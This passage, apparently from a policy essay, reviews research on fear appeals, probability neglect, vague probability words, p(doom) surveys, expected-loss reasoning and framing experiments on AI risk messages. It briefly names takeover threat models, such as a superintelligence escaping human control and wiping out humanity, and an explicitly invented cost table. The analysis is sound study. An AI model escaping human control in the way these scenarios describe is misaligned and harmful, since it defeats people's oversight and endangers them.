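Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined the results of 127 articles, which covered 248 samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by a modest 0.29 standard deviations in the direction they recommended, so the average person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect varied a lot from study to study.

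Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages without one. Witte was therefore right that remedies help, but the researchers found no support for the stronger prediction that fear without a remedy backfires, since messages without efficacy statements still moved people the intended way. They also looked for the kind of turning point Witte described by comparing moderate with high fear in studies that had tested at least three levels of fear. The difference was close to zero, so extra fear appeared neither to help nor to harm, though only 21 samples were suitable for this test and the margin of error was wide.

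Smerecnik and Ruiter tested efficacy statements in a warning about HIV. They told some people that condoms prevent infection and others that infection is possible even with a condom. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculate an effect on intentions of 0.76 for the encouraging statement and −0.19 for the discouraging one. The exact figures mean little because there were only 30 people in each comparison. But the two statements differ in the same way as "a treaty would prevent this" and "nothing will prevent this", on a smaller scale.

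Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, analyzed 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Fear appeals were more effective when they told people that the recommended action works (response efficacy), but telling people they were capable of taking it (self-efficacy) made no detectable difference. This is mildly good news for warnings about AI, since a campaigner can more honestly argue that a treaty would work than that signing one is easy for an ordinary person. The evidence on self-efficacy is thin, however, because only one of the 84 manuscripts varied it separately from response efficacy.

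Some studies have tested messages that cast doubt on the remedy, as a fatalistic message about AI would. In theory, these messages should do the most damage. Taken together, the studies found no significant harm, but there were few of them, probably because researchers think it unethical to tell people that their precautions are useless.

These findings don't transfer easily to AI. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health, and about half the comparisons used people aged 18 to 22. The nearest category to AI was the environment and society, where the average effect across eleven comparisons was only 0.06, close to zero. A 1965 experiment by Powell gives a reason to expect this. Powell threatened men with harm to themselves, their families or the nation. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculated that the threat to the family changed attitudes a great deal (0.84)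 and the threat to the nation hardly at all (0.01). Each comparison had fewer than 30 men, so the study is only suggestive, but a threat to the whole human species might well have a similarly small effect to the threat to the nation.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages stressing only how bad an outcome would be improved attitudes and intentions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Messages that also stressed the audience's own chance of suffering it did change behaviour. The margins of error overlap, so the difference might be due to chance. If the difference is real, warnings that give the size of a disaster but not its likelihood, as several of the AI texts do, leave out something that helps get people to act.

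Researchers still disagree about how far to trust these averages. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute in which some scholars argue that fear works only in very rare cases and otherwise provokes defensive reactions. One reason for caution is that attitudes are easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and in it people who saw the frightening version were no more likely to get a tetanus vaccine.

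These studies all measure whether people do what the message recommends, which a person can do without understanding the danger. They count against the idea that extreme warnings paralyse people, but they do not show whether frightened people judge the odds accurately.

### When the outcome crowds out the odds

Research on how people judge probability gives more support to the distortion claim. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when an outcome stirs strong emotions, people attend to how bad it is and largely ignore how likely it is. He was writing a year after the September 2001 attacks, which led many Americans to stop flying even though some admitted that the danger was tiny.

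His main evidence is an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid some chance of a bad outcome in a hypothetical study. When the outcome was losing $20, the typical person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance and $18 to avoid a 99% chance, roughly in line with the expected losses of $0.20 and $19.80. When it was a short, painful electric shock, the typical person would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance and $10 to avoid a 99% chance, an increase of less than half for a probability 99 times as high.

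Sunstein then ran his own experiment on 83 law students, asking how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students faced a risk of one in a million and others one in 100,000, and half of each group read a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173%, from about $71 to $194. With the gruesome description it rose by only 81%, from about $133 to $241.

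Sunstein calls this highly suggestive, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. The increases were also much closer in dollars, at about $123 and $108, so the apparent neglect depends partly on measuring them in percentages. The clearer result is that nobody came close to paying ten times as much to remove ten times the risk, even when the description was calm.

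Peter Sandman and colleagues found that people felt more threatened by nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, than by an identical level of risk from radon, a naturally occurring gas that doesn't. Outrage affected how threatened people felt about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in the actual risk did. Another study found that people would pay more for flight insurance that covered terrorism than for insurance that covered every cause, terrorism included.

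There are two reasons to be careful with this evidence. First, people in many of these studies only imagined what they would pay, and Sunstein himself expects neglect to shrink when real costs are in view. Second, a related finding from Rottenstreich and Hsee's paper, that people prefer attractive outcomes when these are uncertain, did not hold up in a later test. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, reports that a large project called Many Labs 2 found only a tiny effect in the opposite direction. That test did not repeat the electric-shock experiment, but it weakens the general theory behind that experiment.

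If probability neglect is real, it applies to promises as much as warnings. Sunstein uses the lottery as an example of neglect through hope. A department-store manager, told that the odds of winning were 1 in 76 million, replied, "It's just a number. I'll win." A reader who pictures a world without cancer may similarly not ask whether AI will bring it about. This is the best psychological reason to treat doom messages and utopian messages as one problem, since vivid language could distract readers from the odds in both.

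Neglecting probability can also lead people to ignore a risk instead of panicking about it. Sunstein reports that people sort risks into "safe" and "unsafe" and treat the safe ones as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Yet a person who makes 40,000 trips in a lifetime faces a total risk of about 1%. The same danger can therefore seem safe or unsafe depending on the time period the speaker chooses, which is one reason a probability without a time period is hard to use.

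For the same reason, a vivid warning can correct an error instead of causing one. Sunstein, in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, writes that people are much more likely to protect themselves when reminded of cases that really went wrong. Someone who gives no thought to AI catastrophe and then becomes too frightened of it may have exchanged one wrong estimate for another, and whether the new one is better depends on the true probability. Zeckhauser and Sunstein worry more about overreaction, because most very bad events are very unlikely. They write that people may value removing two dreadful risks almost equally even when one is 20 times as likely as the other. A government that did the same could spend most of its money on the wrong risks.

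### What "likely" means to a reader

A speaker can avoid some of this by stating the odds, but most speakers do so in words, and people disagree about what the words mean. In March 1951 the CIA's Office of National Estimates reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a historian who helped to run the office, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. He then asked his colleagues, who had all approved the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to a passage by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin reproduced in *How likely is “likely”?* (Collins, 2018).

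The CIA has also compared the odds that its analysts and the policymakers who read their reports attach to such words. Some words work well. Both groups most often took "unlikely" to mean 20%, and about four in five people in each group answered within ten points of that. "Serious possibility" still worked poorly, with only about half of each group giving an answer close to the most common one.

The result for "could" is more worrying for the AI debate. The most common answer in both groups was 50%, but only 60% of analysts and 56% of policymakers came within ten points of it. So when an expert says that AI could end humanity, meaning only that it isn't impossible, a reader may think the chance is 50%. Some people may have written 50% to mean "no idea", which also differs from what the expert meant.

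The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives its probability terms fixed definitions. In its reports "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues reported that American volunteers who read sentences from a panel report took "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" to mean much more than 10%, even with the definitions available. Budescu's team later repeated the test in 24 countries and 17 languages and again found that readers' estimates were closer to 50% than the definitions allow.

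For rare catastrophes, this drift exaggerates the danger. A scientist who calls an AI disaster "very unlikely", and means 2%, may leave readers thinking of 20% or more. Budescu and colleagues also found a simple partial remedy. Printing the numerical range beside the word each time, instead of defining it once in a table, brought readers closer to the intended meaning in every country in the study.

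Confusion about likelihood arises even with the sober, secular language of secret intelligence reports and the careful wording of climate scientists. Apocalyptic language may make the confusion worse, but removing it would not make the confusion go away.

### What p(doom) leaves out

AI researchers use p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, to put a number on the risk. A number is clearer than words because 2% and 50% are plainly different claims, whereas two people can both say "serious risk" and mean either. But p(doom) compresses so much that people can agree on the number while disagreeing about everything else.

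Suppose Ann thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will build superintelligence this century, and a 95% chance that it will kill everyone if they do. Ben thinks these chances are 95% and 20%, respectively. Both have a p(doom) of 19%, so a lawmaker who asked only for that number would conclude that they agreed. But Ann should care most about making sure nobody builds superintelligence, and she has little reason to hope that safety research will help. Ben should focus on making it safe, because he thinks it will probably turn out well if somebody builds it.

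An estimate of the probability of doom depends on whether "doom" includes permanent loss of control or only extinction. Some people mean doom by 2100, and others mean doom at any time. Few say whether their estimate assumes that governments carry on as they are or respond to the warnings.

Experts' estimates of AI risk can change with the wording of the question. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They asked some for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same result, and the median was 10%.

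These answers can't both be right, because extinction through loss of control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction from AI by any route. Like the buyers of flight insurance, the researchers seem to have given more weight to a danger once somebody named a cause they could picture. If specialists do this, there is little reason to expect legislators to avoid it.

In the same survey, about 68% of the researchers thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Many experts evidently have both hopes and fears about AI and assign a rough probability to each, so neither the language of doom nor the language of utopia describes their views well.

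Other groups give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated with forecasters who had good records of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a fall in the world's population below 5,000. The median forecaster gave 0.38%, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Both surveys came before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, so the same people might answer differently today. The gap still matters because a budget can depend on it.

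### When a danger is worth acting on

Risk analysts call probability times harm, the last of Kasirzadeh's four meanings of "risk", the expected loss. An action doesn't usually remove a danger, however, but only makes it less likely. It is worth taking if the probability it removes, times the harm, is greater than its cost:

(probability before − probability after) × harm > cost

A newspaper might use "catastrophic" both for somebody using AI to engineer a disease and for a superintelligence escaping human control and wiping out humanity. In this example, a government has $50 billion, enough for one safety programme. All the figures in the table, including the monetary value placed on human extinction, are invented.

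| | Engineered disease | Escaped superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Probability over 20 years | 20% | 0.1% |
| Harm if it happens | $2 trillion | $1,000 trillion |
| Expected loss | $400 billion | $1 trillion |
| Cost of the programme | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Probability after the programme | 10% | 0.099% |
| Loss the programme prevents, on average | $200 billion | $10 billion |

The superintelligence programme costs $50 billion and prevents $10 billion of loss on average, because it removes only one hundredth of an already small probability. It isn't worth the money, whereas the disease programme prevents losses worth four times its cost. A government that looked only at severity, or only compared expected losses, would still choose the superintelligence programme.

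Small changes in the numbers reverse the ranking. If a better superintelligence programme could cut the probability from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would prevent $500 billion of loss on average and would easily be the better choice. "Catastrophic" accurately describes both dangers, so it doesn't help with the decision. The decision depends on the odds and how much the available action would change them, which several of the texts on AI leave out.

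The disagreement among experts also affects whether the superintelligence programme is worth funding. Suppose again that it removes one hundredth of the danger, however large the danger is. If the true probability is the forecasters' 0.38%, the programme prevents $38 billion of loss on average, which is less than it costs. If the true probability is the specialists' 3%, it prevents $300 billion and is well worth the cost. Most people would hear both probabilities as something like "a small chance", but they lead to opposite decisions.

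Many people will object to putting a price on the human species. Some philosophers would count the future generations who would never live, which could make the harm so large that almost any reduction in its probability would justify almost any cost. Others would say that a government should not rely on average outcomes when a single loss would be final. Setting a higher price or giving extra weight to irreversible harm strengthens the case for the superintelligence programme, which is a reason to make these assumptions openly, so that legislators can dispute them.

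A harder objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Sunstein allows that when people cannot assign probabilities at all, they may do well to concentrate on the worst case. AI seems to fall somewhere between that situation and one where the probabilities are known. Experts can give only wide ranges, but a government can still ask which of its programmes would be worth the money across most of the range, and what research would narrow it.

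### "Big bang, low bar"

The philosopher Huw Price thinks people who dismiss warnings about AI are the ones who have forgotten about probability. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) states a rule that engineers already follow: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He proposes the title as a slogan for risk, like "correlation is not causation" in statistics.

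Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and complained of fearmongering narratives. He argues that *Nature* had no body of expertise that could justify dismissing the doomsday, since leading researchers such as Stuart Russell took it seriously, though he doesn't argue that it is likely.

The argument rests mainly on comparing how bad each kind of mistake would be. Emergency rooms admit many people whose chest pains turn out to be harmless, because sending home someone having a heart attack is much worse than wasting a bed. Criminal courts lean the other way, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. With AI, wrongly ignoring a danger of extinction could mean losing everything. Price concludes that people who want to dismiss the danger must meet a far higher standard of proof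 than people who want to investigate it, and that anyone who finds this unfair has misunderstood the principle.

Price uses the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Engineers had warned against the launch the day before, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA officials. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted estimated the actual chance at about 1 in 100. Price suggests commercial aviation as a better comparison for AI, with eight billion lives at stake instead of seven. He estimates that about one in 10 million flights has a serious accident and takes that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk.

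Price answers two objections. The first is that the *Challenger* engineers had objective evidence and people who worry about AI don't. He replies that the engineers had no large trials to rely on either, and that decision-makers often have to work with rough and disputed estimates. The second is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities of enormous harms count, anybody can stop anything by inventing a big enough disaster. Price accepts that this is a fair worry in general and says the response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he thinks the problem doesn't arise for AI, because the probabilities experts give are "very far from tiny".

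That seems right about the surveys. Even the forecasters' 0.38% is 38,000 times as large as 1 in 10 million. The comparison with aviation is loose, though, because the unit there is a flight, which happens 100,000 times a day, and it isn't clear what the equivalent is for AI. It could be a single training run, a new model or a century. But the gap is so large that the choice of unit hardly affects whether the danger deserves attention.

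Price's principle also shows that the missing odds in extreme messages matter less than critics suppose in the early stages of policy. A legislator who is deciding whether to hold a hearing, fund research or ask a laboratory for its test results doesn't need to know whether the probability is 1% or 10%, since either is high enough to justify those steps. A blunt warning with no number can be good enough for these decisions. Once the legislator has to choose between programmes, or decide how much freedom and money to give up, the difference between 1% and 10% can change the decision.

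The principle justifies taking a danger seriously, but it cannot show that any particular remedy is worth its cost. In the invented example, escaped superintelligence at 0.1% is well above Price's threshold, yet the programme against it is still a waste of money. Price doesn't claim otherwise. He wants people to work on the short-term and long-term risks of AI together, and he considers the quarrel between the two camps a distraction.

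The low bar also applies to the remedies, since Amodei and Thiel both fear that attempts to prevent catastrophe could end in tyranny. Under Price's rule, even a small chance of permanent tyranny deserves attention if the outcome is bad enough, and people who invoke the rule against AI cannot reject it when others apply it to the remedies. The two sides would then have to compare how likely each danger is and how much each measure would change it.

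## Randomised experiments on AI warnings and promises

Most of the evidence on fear and probability comes from studies of health messages and imagined payments. In the past few years, researchers have also run framing experiments on messages about AI. These experiments assign people to texts at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be a coincidence must come from the texts.

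These experiments bear mainly on the second step of the distortion claim, that people who hear eschatological language lose the five distinctions. Most measure whether a text makes readers more worried or more hopeful, so inferring its effect on their understanding takes some care.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Researchers have tested the distraction hypothesis more directly than any other part of the critics' case. It appears in the *Nature* editorial that Price attacks. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender also supported it in Scientific American in 2023, urging readers to focus on the harm AI really causes instead of "end-of-humanity hype".

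Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 3,000 people, half of them British. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans. In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic danger, a second read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a fourth read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the style the same across topics.

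The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. In Study 1 they also raised concern about immediate harms, by 0.18 points on the question of what AI could cause, whereas the distraction hypothesis predicts a fall. The rise in Study 3 was 0.12, which might be chance.

One result points the other way. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they adjusted for the number of tests because some differences would look real by chance. After the adjustment, the p-value (the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect) was 0.051. That is just over the usual limit of 0.05, and so small a gap is a poor reason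 to ignore the result. The same readers rated immediate harms as slightly more likely, although that difference was not statistically significant after the adjustment. Both results would make sense if reading about the end of humanity makes a harm such as a biased hiring program seem less serious but no less likely.

Study 3 repeated the question with more people, and the rated impact of immediate harms rose by 0.11 points, which is well within chance variation. The p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a true fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with this result. Study 2's result was most likely partly due to chance, though its half-British sample and different format (each person rated one statement per category instead of all) could also explain the difference.

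This is good evidence that headlines about catastrophe do not make the public care less about bias and misinformation. It is weaker evidence about politics, because people can rate every risk as serious, whereas a committee with three days of hearings has to leave something out. The first two studies also included rankings, which are closer to a real trade-off, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

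In Study 3, people in all four groups thought catastrophe less likely than immediate harms. Five alarming headlines were not enough to reverse that order, which counts against the idea that such language makes people ignore probability. But participants rated the impact of a catastrophe, if it happened, about the same as the impact of immediate harms. Either they did not picture anything like extinction, or the scale's upper limit kept them from rating catastrophe much higher, since someone who rated misinformation at eight could rate extinction at ten at most.

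Critics accuse doom messages of hiding the difference between likelihood and impact. Hoes and Gilardi's question in Study 1 blurred the same distinction, though its wording was neutral. It asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each problem. The researchers realised that answers might mix likelihood with impact, so they asked about each separately from Study 2 onwards.

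Worries about AI may spread from one subject to another instead of competing. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans short texts on AI's environmental benefits or harms and asked them to rate AI's effects on scales from −100 to 100. The texts on harms, which described AI's use of energy, lowered people's opinion of AI's effect on the environment by 29 points and of its effect on humanity in general by about 11. The texts on benefits raised opinions of the environmental effect by 21 points and barely changed opinions of the effect on humanity.

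The asymmetry may arise because the positive text was mostly about saving energy in buildings, while the negative one was about AI more broadly. The spillover, which occurred without any apocalyptic language, counts against the distraction hypothesis, since a warning about one harm made people gloomier about others. It gives the distortion claim some support, because people who think worse of AI's effect on humanity after reading about electricity bills do not seem to be separating the causes.

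### Content against wording

Hoes and Gilardi changed what people read about and kept the style the same. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly changed the style, to find out whether describing AI in human terms misleads people. Critics complain that words such as "thinks" and "decides" make readers overestimate the technology.

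Between January and May 2026 the researchers recruited Americans through an online platform and asked for their views on AI. They then gave each person one of five packets, containing seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles, and asked for their views again. They excluded anybody who failed a reading test, which left 815 people. Four of the packets were neutral explainers, two about chatbot technology and two about the recommendation systems that choose what people see on sites like YouTube. Each pair covered the same facts in different words. For example, according to one version, nobody fully understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

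The wording made almost no difference. Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including who should take the blame when AI does harm, whether people will lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. They used Bayes factors to compare how well the data fit two hypotheses, that the wording had an effect and that it had none. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 outcomes and was inconclusive on the thirteenth.

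The fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One excerpt compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons and said the clock was ticking, a phrase Amodei also uses. The 97 people who read this packet ended up with a much worse view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence that safety testing works (a Bayes factor of about 37).

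Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. This is plausible because changing the subject in their comparison had a large effect, while changing the words had none. For the distortion claim, this would mean that lawmakers should worry about which facts a warning includes rather than whether its language is apocalyptic.

But the comparison is weaker than it looks. The style they varied was human-like description. A reader who is indifferent to whether a model is said to "think" might still react to being told that these are the last days. The Doomsday packet also differed from the others in subject, urgency and tone, so it is unclear which of these moved readers, and its effect might have come entirely from its style. Wording that has no effect in a neutral explainer could also matter a great deal in a text about danger, where readers are already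 anxious.

The test of the Doomsday packet also had a simpler design, comparing readers' answers before and after reading without a control group. Someone who answers a question, reads three alarming articles and then answers the same question again can guess what the researchers expect. On safety testing, the researchers asked different questions before and after, always in the same order, so some of the lost confidence may have come from the change in questions.

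If the loss of belief in testing is real, it deserves more attention than the fall in general opinion. Belief that testing works is a form of response efficacy, which Witte's theory and the studies of fear appeals link more closely to action than any other belief. A warning that weakens this belief could leave people more afraid of AI and less interested in testing, one of the main measures a legislature can take.

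The packet had few clear effects on beliefs about specific causes. It had no clear effect on whether people thought humans would lose control of AI, and the evidence favoured no change in their views on who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace workers. Readers came away thinking that AI was bad for society without clearly changing their minds about how. The distortion claim predicts this pattern, but with only 97 people, the study could have missed real changes on some of these questions.

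*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) also lacked a comparison group, and its result was more dramatic. It surveyed the audience at a Harvard event that combined a talk with a two-sided conversation. The median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe rose from 50% to 70% in one evening, and people became more confident in their estimates. The researchers read this as a sign that the audience had updated its beliefs in response to what it heard. But people carried along by a good speaker would become more confident too, and without a comparison group the study couldn't separate the two explanations. The question was carefully worded, though, because it asked about advanced AI "developed unimpeded", a condition that most p(doom) figures leave out.

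### Tone and stories

Johanna Roniger's Oxford master's dissertation, *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, comes closest to testing the tone of an extinction warning. It reports an experiment with 1,200 Americans, some of whom read one of three articles. All three said that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by escaping control. The fearful article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one highlighted promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

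The fearful article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of people who read no article. It also raised their estimates of how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful one, though the differences between the three were too small to rule out chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and had more faith that regulation would work, and these two beliefs explain at least part of the higher support. The fearful article led to the most support for a six-month pause in AI development.

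So fear made people think the danger was greater, and confidence in a remedy helped make them want it, which fits the research on fear appeals. But the articles differed in content as well as tone. The hopeful one described measures against the danger, and a reader who learns that others are working on a problem has reason to think it less likely to end in disaster. With only one article for each tone, any other quirk of the writing could also be responsible. Roniger advises caution because this was her first study of the kind and she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

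Stories have a similar effect to fear. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Tabi Ward led an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read about one danger, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Half the texts followed a single victim and half gave statistics about the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised concern, but the stories about a single victim raised it more, and their vividness accounted for the difference. The most compelling story, about the victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one not taken from a real news report.

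A legislator deciding what to fund needs statistics, but this experiment suggests that the version with fewer of them worries people more. The researchers say they take no view on whether more concern is good, and they mention the television series *Chernobyl* as a possible case of going too far.

*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two German trials run in August 2025, and wording mattered in one of them. In the first trial, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article stressed either progress or risk. It also described the chatbot as machine-like (precise and objective), as human-like (warm and empathetic), or in neither way.

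Among people who read neither description, the progress version raised trust in the AI by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. Machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points in the risk version, perhaps because those readers wanted reassurance, but added nothing in the progress version. A few adjectives could therefore raise trust about as much as the whole progress frame did.

This contradicts Hou and colleagues less than it seems to. Calling a chatbot precise and objective gives people a reason to trust it, whereas changing "behave" to "exhibit patterns" gives them no reason to believe anything. Style and content differ by degree, and an experiment on eschatological language would also have trouble separating them. "The final threshold" is a dramatic phrase, but it also implies that the change will be sudden and irreversible.

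### Warnings move people more than promises

The distortion claim covers utopian as well as doom messages, and several experiments have compared good news about AI with bad. In one from May 2024, about 1,700 Americans read an optimistic or pessimistic mock news article of roughly 400 words, and another 1,330 read only a definition of AI. The optimistic article promised better diagnoses, safer streets and personal tutoring. The pessimistic one covered the same topics and said, for example, that students might stop learning to write.

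On seven-point scales, the pessimistic article lowered people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points, and the optimistic one raised them by 0.40. Only the pessimistic article changed support for federal regulation, raising it by 0.21 points. It also made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI, and it slightly reduced their faith in science generally.

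Neither article promised paradise or predicted extinction, but an earlier American experiment used a sentence close to each extreme. Some people read that AI could "solve many of the world's problems" and others that it "could spell the end of humanity". Support for developing AI was 59% in the first group, 55% in the second and 58% among people who read neither. The two experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but a detailed account of ordinary harms seems to have changed people's views much more than one sentence about the end of humanity.

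For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Some read a statement on automation and AI by a fictional politician. The optimistic politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, the pessimistic one predicted worse conditions and fewer jobs, and the balanced one mentioned both and called the future uncertain. Readers had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

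Among people who read no statement, 64% thought that politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4.0, and the optimistic one, which promised prosperity, lowered it by 2.6. When Battiston and colleagues asked which policies people wanted, the three statements had mostly similar effects. Each slightly raised support for regulation, redistribution and education. However, the optimistic statement also raised support for innovation tax credits, and support for a robot tax was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one.

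This is some of the better evidence for the distortion claim, and it comes from speeches about jobs that didn't mention the end of the world. The gloomy speeches made people want politicians to act but mostly didn't help them decide what politicians should do.

The researchers also let people sign a real petition on Change.org, which is a harder test than a question about attitudes. About 45% of those who had read no statement were willing to sign one. The optimistic statement lowered willingness by 3 percentage points and the balanced one by 3.5, while the pessimistic one made no clear difference. Only about 3% of the whole sample actually signed, and just over half of those chose the balanced petition. The researchers suggest that politicians rarely campaign on AI partly because speeches about it seem to calm voters and move them towards the middle. When they surveyed 2,991 of the participants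 again about two months later, they found no difference in policy preferences between people who had read different statements.

The second German trial also found a weak effect. Silva Luna and colleagues gave 868 people an article on AI and labour shortages that emphasised either progress or risk, then had them use a chatbot to learn about an unrelated subject. The article had no direct effect on how people judged the chatbot. It had a slight indirect effect, because the progress version made people less afraid and less fearful people trusted the chatbot a little more. Hope had no such effect.

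Inattention may make all these effects look smaller than they are. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions, but relaxed the rule after finding it would have removed about three-quarters of participants. People reading a speech by a politician they have heard of, or a book they chose to buy, presumably pay closer attention.

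### Making a distant danger feel near

Critics of apocalyptic language often suggest making warnings concrete instead. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a way to do this with AI in *The As-If Machine*. A program asks people about their circumstances and writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts their lives. They then continue the story for a few minutes, accepting or ignoring phrases the program suggests.

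The researchers tested it on two dangers. In one, the participant waits 14 months to see a specialist because the government has cut money for training. In the other, a cyberattack on satellites disrupts everyday life. About 1,000 people took part in the first experiment and 900 in the second. Some participants instead read a story by experts on the same issue, and others used the program to write about an unrelated topic, such as meeting a celebrity.

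Writing a personal story made the danger feel closer to people's own lives than reading the experts' story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. It also raised support for protective measures compared with the experts' story, by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, where support was not clearly higher than among people who had written about something irrelevant. Effects tended to be larger among people who knew little about the subject, as most people do about superintelligence.

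Nobody has tried the program on AI catastrophe, and its success with satellites is only partly reassuring. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe a distant event as one that is remote in time, place, social connection or likelihood, so a story that brings it closer may make it feel more probable without giving any evidence that it is. A concrete scenario gives people a cause and a sequence of events, which the one-sentence extinction statement lacks, but it may also make them worse at judging how likely the catastrophe is.

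### What happens with legislators

All these participants were members of the public, but the third step of the distortion claim is about policymakers. The one large randomised test of AI messages on policymakers dates from late 2021. For *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, Schiff and Schiff (2024) worked with a think tank to email the offices of all of the roughly 7,300 American state legislators. Some emails told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information, and the rest only described the think tank. All of them invited the legislator to a webinar.

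*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that stories raised engagement by 34% and expert information raised it by 28%, compared with the plain emails. The researchers measured engagement by link clicks and by webinar registration and attendance. It made no difference whether an email stressed competition with China or ethical problems. Offices in states with little experience of AI policy responded more.

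Stories and information produced nearly the same results, so officials don't seem to need drama to take an interest in a technical subject. But a click is only a sign of attention and doesn't show what the person understood. None of the emails mentioned extinction or utopia, and in 2021 hardly any legislator had heard much about either.

Findings about the public may not apply to officials. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies, even though advocates have long believed that stories win support. Perhaps legislators learn to discount stories because they hear them every day.

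### The experiment nobody has run

The table sets out what each experiment varied. "Same facts" means that the groups read the same information in different words.

| Study | What differed between groups | About AI catastrophe? | Same facts? | Policymakers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Subject of the headlines | One group | No | No |
| Hou and colleagues, neutral packets | Human-like or plain wording | No | Yes | No |
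| Hou and colleagues, Doomsday packet | None: same readers, before and after | Yes | No | No |
| Roniger | Fearful, hopeful or mixed tone | Yes | Partly | No |
| *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* | One victim or statistics | Partly | Partly | No |
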